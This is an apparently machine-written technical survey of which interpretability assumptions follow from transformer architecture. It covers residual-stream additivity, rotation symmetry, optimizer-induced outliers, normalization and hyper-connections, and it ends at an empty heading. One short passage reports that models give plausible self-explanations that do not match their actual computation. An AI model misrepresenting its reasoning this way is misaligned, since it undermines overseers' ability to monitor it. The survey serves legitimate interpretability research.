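# Which interpretability assumptions follow from transformer architecture alone

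## How a transformer computes and what interpretability tools assume

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by examining the computations inside it. Most recent work in the field concerns the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Developers choose the design and the training process, and training produces the internal mechanisms. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand these mechanisms and almost never do. Researchers hope that understanding them better will let people monitor a model for signs of dangerous reasoning or predict what it will do in untested situations.

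Interpretability tools rely on assumptions about how a transformer stores and moves information. Some of these follow from the transformer's equations, so they hold for any model that uses those equations, including future ones. Others describe the models trained so far, with current data and methods. If a lab's next model keeps the same equations but is trained differently, a safety argument that relies on the second kind of assumption needs new evidence.

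Published interpretability papers seldom state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed those assumptions in part and four stated none. A second check, of thirty papers, also found no such section, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one. The ten-paper check is better evidence, but Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so it can't show how common the omission is.

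### From tokens to probabilities

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design used in the GPT series. They take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents this computation in a form that gives the same results as the original formulas but keeps each component's contribution separate. Vectors are written as rows, so matrices multiply them from the right.

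The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for the token at position $i$ becomes the vector $x_i$. To represent word order, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, while Llama models rotate the query and key vectors (introduced shortly) by an angle that depends on position. From here on, $x_i$ is called the *residual stream* at position $i$. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Its width $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

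A layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, $\hat{x}_i$. LayerNorm, the older recipe, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each coordinate:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Modern models normalize the input to each block ("pre-layer normalization"), so the residual stream itself remains unnormalized.

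An attention head moves information between positions. Its query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ shrink the normalized vectors to a small width $d_h$, often 64 or 128. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets a weight:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad q_i=\hat{x}_iW_Q,\quad k_j=\hat{x}_jW_K$$

This step, exponentiating and then dividing by the total, is the *softmax* function. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights at each position sum to one. The sum stops at $i$ because the model may not look ahead. A value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$ then determine what the head carries to position $i$:

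$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,\hat{x}_j\,W_VW_O$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) points out that an attention head does two separable jobs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. The heads in a layer run independently, and the layer sums their outputs.

After attention comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. It multiplies by a matrix $W_{in}$, applies a fixed curve $g$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$. The numbers that leave $g$ are the model's *neurons*, typically four for every coordinate of the stream. One full layer is therefore two additions:

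$$x_i^{mid}=x_i+\sum_{\text{heads}}\text{head}_i,\qquad x_i^{next}=x_i^{mid}+g(\hat{x}_i^{mid}W_{in})\,W_{out}$$

GPT-3 stacks 96 such layers. At the end the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A last softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Unrolling all the additions gives the formula on which much of the field relies:

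$$x^{final}=x^{embedding}+\sum_{\text{all heads}}\text{head}+\sum_{\text{all MLPs}}\text{MLP}$$

The equations don't specify the entries of the matrices. These entries start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps so that the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next.

### What each tool takes for granted

Direct logit attribution works on that last sum. It multiplies the output of one head or MLP by a token's column of $W_U$ and treats the result as the component's contribution to that token's score. This requires *additive contributions*, meaning that the score must be a sum of separate amounts, one from each component. The method measures only a component's direct effect on the output and ignores its effect through later layers. The logit lens, a related method, applies $W_U$ to the stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining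 layers. Ferrando and colleagues note that it fails to produce a plausible prediction in some models.

Researchers who use probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders treat *features as directions*. They assume that each feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output). A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property such as positive sentiment from the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

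A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to or subtracts from the stream while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which subtracting a multiple of the sentiment direction was enough to produce text of the opposite sentiment. Steering requires stronger assumptions about the geometry than probing does, because the strength of a feature must grow with the length of the vector, and the added vector must not disturb too much else.

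A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. It is a two-layer network that rewrites an activation $z$ as

$$h=\text{ReLU}\big((z-b_{dec})W_{enc}+b_{enc}\big),\qquad \hat{z}=hW_{dec}+b_{dec}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $h$ has many more entries than $z$. Training minimizes $\|z-\hat{z}\|_2^2+\alpha\|h\|_1$. The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second keeps most entries of $h$ at zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few rows of the dictionary $W_{dec}$. An SAE therefore needs features to be directions and also needs few of them to be active at once. Sharkey and colleagues count both among the method's weak points.

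Some of the earliest work examined single neurons by collecting the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for what they have in common. This method assumes *meaningful coordinates*. The curve $g$ partly supports this assumption because it acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the result. But most neurons respond to inputs with no apparent connection to each other.

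In activation patching, a researcher records an activation while the model processes "Paris is in", inserts it into a run on "Rome is in", and checks whether the prediction flips from Italy to France. If it does, the patched component contributed to the answer. Lin and Liu list further conditions for calling it the mechanism: the chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the measured output must reflect the property of interest. These conditions are hard to meet in real models, because later components sometimes compensate for one that the researcher has disturbed.

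An attention map displays the weights $a_{ij}$, often as lines or shading over the text. A large weight can still move almost nothing between positions, which matters because readers take the map as a picture of *attention as information flow*. By the formula for a head, position $i$ receives $a_{ij}\hat{x}_jW_VW_O$ from position $j$, and this is tiny if $W_VW_O$ shrinks $\hat{x}_j$ to almost nothing.

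Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer, requires no access to the model's internals. This method assumes that *whatever drives the answer appears in the text*. Ferrando and colleagues and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) both report that several research groups have found self-explanations that people judge plausible but that do not match the model's computation.

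### What "architecture alone" leaves out

The architecture consists of the equations above, the number of layers and heads, the width of the residual stream, the type of normalization, and the choice of function $g$. An assumption follows from architecture alone if we can establish it without knowing the model's training data, training objective, optimizer, or numerical precision. Each of these four factors can affect what a researcher finds.

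*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when the process behind the training data splits into conditionally independent factors, transformers store the factors in orthogonal subspaces, so the directions used for one factor are at right angles to those used for the others. They do this even when they have room to store everything jointly. A researcher who finds separate subspaces has therefore learned something about the data as well as the network. The training objective also matters. Ferrando and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jiang and others that attributes the linear layout of concepts largely to the goal of predicting the next word, along with the built-in tendencies of gradient descent.

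The optimizer is the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves all the weights along the direction that reduces the error fastest. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, also keeps a running record for each weight and uses it to rescale that weight's step. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a thought experiment of rotating the parameter space, training the network, and then undoing the rotation. SGD produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. Adam's updates therefore depend on the choice of coordinate axes, even where the transformer's equations do not.

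*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by training GPT-2 models with different optimizers and computing the kurtosis of the stream. Kurtosis is about 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few coordinates take extreme values. It was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also rescales each weight's step), and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model also learned slowest and predicted worst, so its low kurtosis alone might only reflect weak training. Kaul and colleagues therefore built a version of Adam that keeps its records in rotated coordinates, and the extreme values disappeared with no loss in performance.

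Newer optimizers have their own effects on the trained model. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds that Muon produces weight matrices that stretch all directions by nearly equal amounts, while Adam's stretch some far more than others. But according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Muon alone did not suppress extreme activations well enough. Combining Muon with two other changes, one of them a normalization with a single scale per layer, prevented them in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

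Numerical precision is the last of the four. The equations use real numbers, but hardware rounds them, so a theorem about the unrounded function may not hold for the function that runs on the chip. The difference is usually negligible, but heavy rounding can break a model. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 3.1-8B to 4 bits with a basic method, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 10.2 to over two million. The perplexity of a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model that they had trained to avoid extreme values rose from 13.3 to 13.6.

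### Four grades of support

Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, divides the properties of attention heads into two kinds. Mechanism-level properties follow from the algebra and hold for any weights and any input. Model-level regularities appear in every language model that Lee tested, but the mechanism doesn't require them. The division is sound, but it leaves out results that hold for almost all weights and results that hold only in models that have mastered a certain task, so this report uses four grades to cover them.

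An **identity** is a statement that holds for every setting of the model's weights and every input. For example, the attention weights at each position sum to one, since softmax divides by the total.

A **generic property** holds for all weight settings except a set of measure zero, meaning that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in that set. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that it is a generic property of transformers that two different prompts lead to different final vectors at the last position. Exceptions are easy to build, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Random initialization will not produce one, and neither will gradient descent under the conditions of the proof. Rounding the weights or activations falls outside those conditions and can make different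 prompts produce the same vector.

A **conditional necessity** is a property that any model of a given architecture must have if it performs a specified task well. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies models built only from softmax attention on a task where the correct output is the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero otherwise. Any such model that does this accurately must have at least one head that puts almost all of its attention on the first token, regardless of the text's content. This is because attention weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere harmless when the correct output is zero. The result depends on both the task and softmax. Ran-Milo constructs a model that solves the same task without attending to the first token, using an attention formula whose weights don't have to sum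 to one.

A **learned regularity** is a property of trained models that the architecture does not require. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream and found extreme values in about 20 to 60 of them at a typical layer. They then trained a version whose normalization treats all directions alike and rotated its weights at random, and its performance hardly changed. Since a random rotation spreads the extreme values over all the coordinates, no task requires a model of that architecture to have them.

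| Grade | Evidence that places an assumption there | Evidence that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A proof from the equations | One weight setting and one input that break it |
| Generic property | A proof that the exceptions have measure zero; for trained models, also a proof that training avoids them | A region of weight settings with positive volume where it fails |
| Conditional necessity | A proof that covers every model that does the task well; for real models, also signs that they perform such a task | One model of the same architecture that does the task well without it |
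| Learned regularity | A survey of trained models, together with a weight setting or a training run that lacks the property | A proof that the architecture requires it, or trained models that mostly lack it |

Experiments can help where proofs are missing, and the easiest is to repeat an analysis on the same architecture with random weights. If the finding looks the same, it isn't evidence of something the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for making this check routine. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found "social" activity in a dead fish. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on a language model with fully random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar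 problem with SAEs.

A property that fails at random weights is neither an identity, which would hold there by definition, nor a generic property, which would hold there with probability one. Extreme activations are a clear example. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that kurtosis rose during training to more than 10,000 times its starting value, under every normalization tried in pre-norm models.

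A property can hold across randomly initialized transformers without following from the architecture's equations, because random initialization samples weights from one particular distribution. For example, Lee found that the key vectors in a head have similar lengths across positions in both trained and randomly initialized models, but a designer could pick weights that make one key far longer than the rest.

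Retraining a model with one thing changed gives stronger evidence. If a property disappears when only the optimizer changes, and performance holds, the architecture did not require that property. Replacing a component changes the architecture itself, so a property that disappears then suggests that the old component was a cause. Kaul and colleagues made both kinds of change. They first added 1 to the denominator of softmax, so that the attention weights no longer had to sum to one, and the share of cases where the first token drew the most attention fell from 53% to 2%. The extreme activations remained until they also changed the optimizer, so the two properties have different main causes.

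Surveys of trained models are the weakest of these tests because the models share much more than their architecture. Lee's sixteen models come from seven families, but all learned to predict the next token of mostly English text. Most transformers are also trained with Adam or a close variant. A survey cannot separate the effect of a training practice that all its models share from the effect of the architecture, however many released models it covers.

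## The residual stream: additive updates and the choice of basis

Two facts about the residual stream hold for any weights. The vector at the end of the network is a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each head and MLP. Once the normalization is written in a suitable form, the coordinate axes of that vector also have no special role in the computation. Most trained models nevertheless have a few coordinates with much larger values than the others, in large part because of the optimizer.

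### Splitting a logit into contributions

We can write that sum as $x=c_1+\dots+c_n$, an identity that doesn't depend on the details of the components. The survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, uses the same additive form for models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, and for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs.

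Direct logit attribution carries the sum through to the output. With RMSNorm, let $s$ be the root mean square of $x$, $\gamma$ the learned gain, and $u_t$ the column of $W_U$ for token $t$. Then

$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{(x\odot\gamma)\cdot u_t}{s}=\sum_k\frac{(c_k\odot\gamma)\cdot u_t}{s}$$

The divisor $s$ depends on all the components together, so the split is only meaningful with $s$ held at the value it took in that run. Take a stream with two coordinates, a gain of 1, and $u_t=(2,1)$:

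| Component | Output | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8 |
| Head | (4, −3) | (8 − 3)/5 = 1.0 |
| MLP | (2, 2) | (4 + 2)/5 = 1.2 |
| Final stream | (7, 1), with $s=5$ | 15/5 = 3.0 |

The terms can be split further, because a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to and an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues multiply out all the terms for a model with one attention layer, no MLP and no normalization, which gives one term for each path from input token to output token. The path that skips attention is $W_EW_U$. It moves nothing between positions, so it can only express which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

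The method works on a model small enough to check by hand. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer, two-head model to read two names, then a repeat of one of them, and output the name that was not repeated. The residual stream had eight coordinates, and the model had no normalization, so there was no divisor to hold constant. The first head wrote mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the second wrote mostly along their difference, correct minus incorrect. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name and doubles the correct one.

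The first head raises the logits of both names about equally, but looking only at the correct name's logit would credit it with half the answer. Researchers therefore usually attribute the *difference* between two logits.

### A contribution is not a causal effect

Deleting the head would not necessarily lower the logit by 1.0, the head's contribution in the table above, because the MLP comes after the head and its input would change. Before normalization, that input would be (1, 2) instead of (5, −1). Suppose the MLP then writes (4, 2) instead of (2, 2). If the divisor stays at 5, the MLP's contribution rises from 1.2 to 2.0, and the logit falls only from 3.0 to 2.8. The additive identity doesn't rule this out, because it describes a single run and deleting a component creates a different one.

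Direct attribution can also understate a head's importance. A head can matter a great deal while contributing nothing directly to the model's output, if it determines where a later head attends. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each and found that the second head used the first head's output mainly in its queries and keys. Direct attribution assigns the result to the second head alone.

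Trained models compensate for deleted parts, which researchers call *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated (its effect removed), another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families and sizes, on text from the full training distribution. Self-repair appeared throughout, but it was noisy. On most text it restored only part of the head's direct effect, and on some prompts it overshot.

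Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair to at least two mechanisms. First, removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. This alone could repair up to 30% of the direct effect. Second, a small set of neurons normally cancels part of the head's output. When the head is removed, these neurons have less to cancel, so the logit falls by less than expected. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of such neurons in 2021, with output weights pointing roughly opposite to their input weights, and suggested that they clear space in the stream for later layers.

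The additive split therefore has the strongest grade of support, but the architecture does not support the causal reading. How much a model repairs itself is learned, so researchers have to measure it in each model by intervening.

### Why the architecture singles out no coordinate

Suppose we rotate the stream by replacing every $x$ with $xR$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix ($RR^\top=I$). With a few changes to the weights, the model still computes exactly the same function.

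1. Fold the gain into the weights. RMSNorm divides by the length of $x$ (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by its own entry of $\gamma$. That multiplication can move into the next matrix: replace $W$ with $\text{diag}(\gamma)W$ for each of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_{in}$ and $W_U$. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) does the same with LayerNorm's coefficients before comparing models, since it leaves the function unchanged.
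2. Rotate everything that writes to the stream. $W_E$, $W_O$ and $W_{out}$ become $W_ER$, $W_OR$ and $W_{out}R$, as do any biases or position vectors added to the stream.
3. Counter-rotate everything that reads from it, so that each folded $W$ becomes $R^\top W$.

A rotation preserves length, so the divisor $s$ does not change, and each component receives

$$\frac{xR}{s}\,R^\top W=\frac{x}{s}\,W$$

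The layer's internal computation is therefore unchanged, and its output is rotated in the way the next layer expects. In the numerical example, turning the axes by 45 degrees sends (7, 1) to (4.24, 5.66) and $u_t$ to (0.71, 2.12). Their dot product is still 15 and the logit is still 3, but the first coordinate no longer dominates.

Without normalization, any invertible matrix could replace $R$. RMSNorm restricts $R$ to transformations that preserve length. These also preserve the angle between two feature directions, so that angle is a property of the computation. Whether coordinate 304 is large depends on the choice of basis. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so the same argument covers only rotations that leave the all-ones direction in place.

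The hidden layer of the MLP has no such freedom, because the curve $g$ acts on each neuron separately. Take ReLU and the values (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back returns (1, −1), a different answer. Reordering the neurons is harmless, but mixing them isn't. The architecture therefore gives the MLP's hidden layer a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the computation singles out, and it gives the residual stream none. (The queries and keys inside an attention head have a rotational freedom of their own.)

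### How researchers traced the outliers to Adam

In trained models, some coordinates have much larger values than others. If nothing singled out a coordinate, large features should be spread across all of them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a typical pattern in which a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the usual value at a single token position, largely regardless of the input. Other coordinates are unusually large at nearly every position.

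In their 2023 study of a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues looked for whatever was breaking the symmetry. They measured it with kurtosis. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a bell curve, so a stream without preferred axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. Their model's was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 after they rotated the activations at random. (The test works in one direction only, since a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary.)

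"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" first tests whether LayerNorm causes the outliers, since it treats coordinates individually. Replacing it with a version that has a single gain for the whole vector made the tails, if anything, heavier. The paper then tests rounding by training new models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream itself had a kurtosis of 3, but the outliers reappeared along the axes that the layers used internally. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished. Both models performed as well as the original.

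The outliers thus follow the axes in which the weights are stored, provided the layers share those axes. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed this to Adam's rescaling of updates, the main remaining operation that acts on each coordinate separately.

Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes. On its first update, Adam's rescaling turns a gradient of (3, 1) into a step along (1, 1). If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, apply the same rule, and rotate the result back, the step points along (1, 0) instead. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves that SGD's step is the same with or without the rotation, for any rotation.

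Maes and colleagues also found that Adam trains models faster with the usual parameter axes. Randomly rotating the whole parameter space slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for an image model.

The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* tests the idea directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD run took about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so weak training can't explain the result.

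Kaul and colleagues' results with 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models support the same conclusion. With eight times the training, SGD with momentum reached a perplexity of 25.3, compared with 26.6 for Adam, and a kurtosis of only 5. OrthoAdam, their rotated version of Adam, reduced kurtosis to 3.0 without the longer training.

That result also depended on the model having a single normalization gain and the modified softmax, whose weights need not sum to one. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored a separate gain for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to 381. It was 188 when they restored full LayerNorm and 323 when they restored ordinary softmax.

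The symmetry argument accounts for the gains by folding them into the next matrix, which shows that a rotated model can compute the same function. During training, however, the gains are still separate parameters, each tied to one coordinate. Removing them is not enough to prevent outlier features under Adam. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*, a normalization with no trainable gain produced the highest kurtosis of those compared.

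The softmax result is harder to explain. Rotating the stream leaves every query-key product unchanged, so softmax alone cannot make any coordinate special. In longer runs of the 130-million-parameter model, changing only the optimizer cut kurtosis from 142 to 20 at later positions, but only from 515 to 447 at the first position, where attention sinks form. It is unclear why the remaining outliers there still line up with the axes.

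Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, demonstrates Adam's dependence on axes more cleanly, but the experiment tests rotations inside attention heads and does not measure outliers in the stream. Singh trained pairs of two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47. Both members of a pair initially computed the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one had each head's query and key matrices rotated together. A control pair differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

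After one step under Adam, the difference between the rotated pair's outputs was about 10,000 times that of the control pair. By the end of training, the products of the rotated pair's query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under SGD, and under an Adam variant with one shared step size for all weights, the rotated pair stayed as close together as the control pair.

### What changes with Muon

Singh's analysis also predicts which optimizers are unaffected by the choice of axes, and Muon is one of them. Muon factors the momentum matrix, an average of recent gradients, as $U\Sigma V^\top$ and updates along $UV^\top$, so every direction gets the same step size. Rotating the input by $Q$ changes the momentum matrix to $U\Sigma V^\top Q$ and the update to $UV^\top Q$, which is the same step rotated. In the twin experiment, Muon's rotated pair eventually drifted apart, but its control pair drifted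 apart by the same amount.

But switching to Muon alone does not remove the outliers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens to measure what each further change contributes. They varied the optimizer for the embedding matrices, which is usually still Adam when the rest of the model uses Muon. They also tried using a single normalization gain, and adding one trainable matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding, which can spread large values over many coordinates.

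| Optimizer for most matrices | Optimizer for embeddings | Normalization gain | Extra matrix | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | Per coordinate | No | 1,819 |
| Muon | Adam | Per coordinate | No | 1,575 |
| Muon | Adam | Per coordinate | Yes | 703 |
| Muon | Muon | Per coordinate | No | 361 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 67 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 0.04 |

The outliers disappeared only when every part of the setup that treats coordinates individually was removed or offset, as one would expect from the rotation argument. At full precision, the last model performed as well as the first, with a perplexity of 11.2 against 11.4.

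This matters for current models because the field is moving away from Adam. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with Muon. These models may still have outliers. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training had loss spikes tied to outliers in its mixture-of-experts layers, although those outliers may not be in the fixed coordinates discussed here.

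The optimizer also affects other properties of the activations. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that activations are much sparser in models trained with AdamW, the common variant of Adam, than in models trained with Muon. Switching optimizers only for fine-tuning has little effect on sparsity. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two.

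### Whether the outliers have a function

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that these outliers serve a function, which implies that they may not be safe to remove. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by its length, so a model can use one very large coordinate to shrink all the others. In one of their mixture-of-experts models, coordinate 304 was large for almost every token, and the normalization gain for that coordinate fell as low as 0.004. The large value therefore set the divisor but contributed almost nothing to the normalized output.

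Their interventions support this. In a 2-billion-parameter model whose activations peaked around 6,000, capping values at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Replacing normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately cut the peak to 73 but raised the loss by 0.259. When they instead added a small learned gate after each normalization, which gave the model an explicit way to rescale, the peak fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly, even though they still trained with Adam. Both models in that comparison already had a gate on attention.

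These findings and the optimizer experiments mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Qiu and colleagues explain why a large component in the stream is useful to a model. Rescaling works equally well whether that component points along a coordinate axis or in some other direction, because only its length affects the divisor. Adam and the per-coordinate gains explain why the component ends up on an axis.

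If this is right, a model with a kurtosis of 3 could still have one dominant direction that kurtosis can't detect. Park and colleagues found something similar inside attention. Their outlier-free model still had attention sinks, but the queries and keys behind them had large values spread over many coordinates. A dominant direction is a problem for comparing activations by cosine similarity whether or not it lies on an axis.

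### Designs that change the stream itself

Some newer architectures replace the single stream. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel from which they decode the answer. The usual outlier formed again inside that channel, in a fixed coordinate at the start token. "Robust" here means that the outlier survived one change of architecture, which doesn't show that the architecture requires it.

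Hyper-connections, proposed by Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance in *Hyper-Connections* (2024), go further and keep several copies of the stream at each position. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per copy. Each attention or MLP block $F$ then performs the update

$$X^{next}=AX+b\,F(cX)$$

Here $c$ blends the copies into one input for the block, $b$ distributes the block's output among the copies, and $A$ mixes the copies with each other. An ordinary transformer has one copy and $A=b=c=1$. Unrolling $L$ blocks gives

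$$X^{final}=A_L\cdots A_1X_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}A_L\cdots A_{l+1}\,b_l\,F_l$$

The final state is still a sum with one term per block, so direct logit attribution still works, but each term now has a weight that depends on all the later mixing matrices. When the model computes $A$, $b$ and $c$ from the input, the researcher has to record their values during the run and hold them fixed, as with the normalization divisor.

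A long product of unconstrained matrices can grow very large. DeepSeek's *mHC: Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2025) reports that ordinary hyper-connections could amplify signals nearly 3,000-fold in a 27-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's version requires every $A$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to one. This constraint reduced the amplification by about three orders of magnitude.

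The constraint also simplifies attribution. Because the columns sum to one, mixing the copies does not change their total. If the model adds the copies together before the unembedding, as the original hyper-connections do, all the mixing matrices drop out, and block $l$ contributes $F_l$ times the sum of the entries of $b_l$. (DeepSeek enforces the constraint with an iterative procedure, so this holds up to a small error.)

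The rotation symmetry also still holds, because $A$ acts on the copies and $R$ acts on the coordinates within each copy, so $(AX)R=A(XR)$. As before, the weights that read the stream absorb the inverse rotation.

The copies themselves can be relabeled but not freely blended, much like the neurons of an MLP. Swapping two copies is an allowed choice of $A$, but in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same swap has an entry of −1, which DeepSeek's constraint forbids. Using a probe or steering vector on such a model therefore requires choosing which copy, or which mixture of copies, to read from or write to, a choice that doesn't arise with an ordinary stream.

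## Normalization: what it discards and what it fixes

A transformer layer reads the residual stream through a normalization step, which discards some of the stream's information regardless of the weights. This limits what probes, steering vectors and attribution can show. Other facts that researchers associate with normalization, such as the growth of the stream from layer to layer, describe trained models and don't follow from the equations.

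### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm discard

Without the learned gain and shift, LayerNorm computes $(x-\mu)/\sigma$ and RMSNorm computes $x/r$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the $d$ coordinates and

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2},\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Three small streams show the difference:

| Stream | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −3) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) |
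| (30, 0, −30) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) |
| (13, 10, 7) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (1.26, 0.97, 0.68) |

Multiplying $x$ by a positive number multiplies $\sigma$ and $r$ by the same number, which then cancels. Both normalizations therefore discard the length of the stream and keep its direction. Adding the same amount to every coordinate changes $\mu$ but not $x-\mu$, so LayerNorm also discards the mean. These results are exact except for the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

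The definition of $\sigma$ also gives $\|x-\mu\|=\sqrt d\,\sigma$, so every output of LayerNorm has length $\sqrt d$. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, use this to split LayerNorm into two steps: a projection that removes the all-ones direction, and a rescaling onto a sphere. RMSNorm does only the second. The learned gain then stretches each axis by its own factor and turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Angular Steering* (2025) points out. (The final normalization does the same before the unembedding, so a model's logits lie on an ellipsoid too.)

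Normalization discards only the common scale, and a model can preserve even that by holding one component of the stream constant. With an extra coordinate fixed at 1, the first two streams become (1, 3, 0, −3) and (1, 30, 0, −30). These vectors point in different directions, so the next layer can distinguish them.

The length of the residual stream also still matters, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalized vector. If two streams point in the same direction and one is ten times as long, the next MLP adds the same vector to both, but this changes the longer one's direction much less.

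### Attribution with a frozen scale

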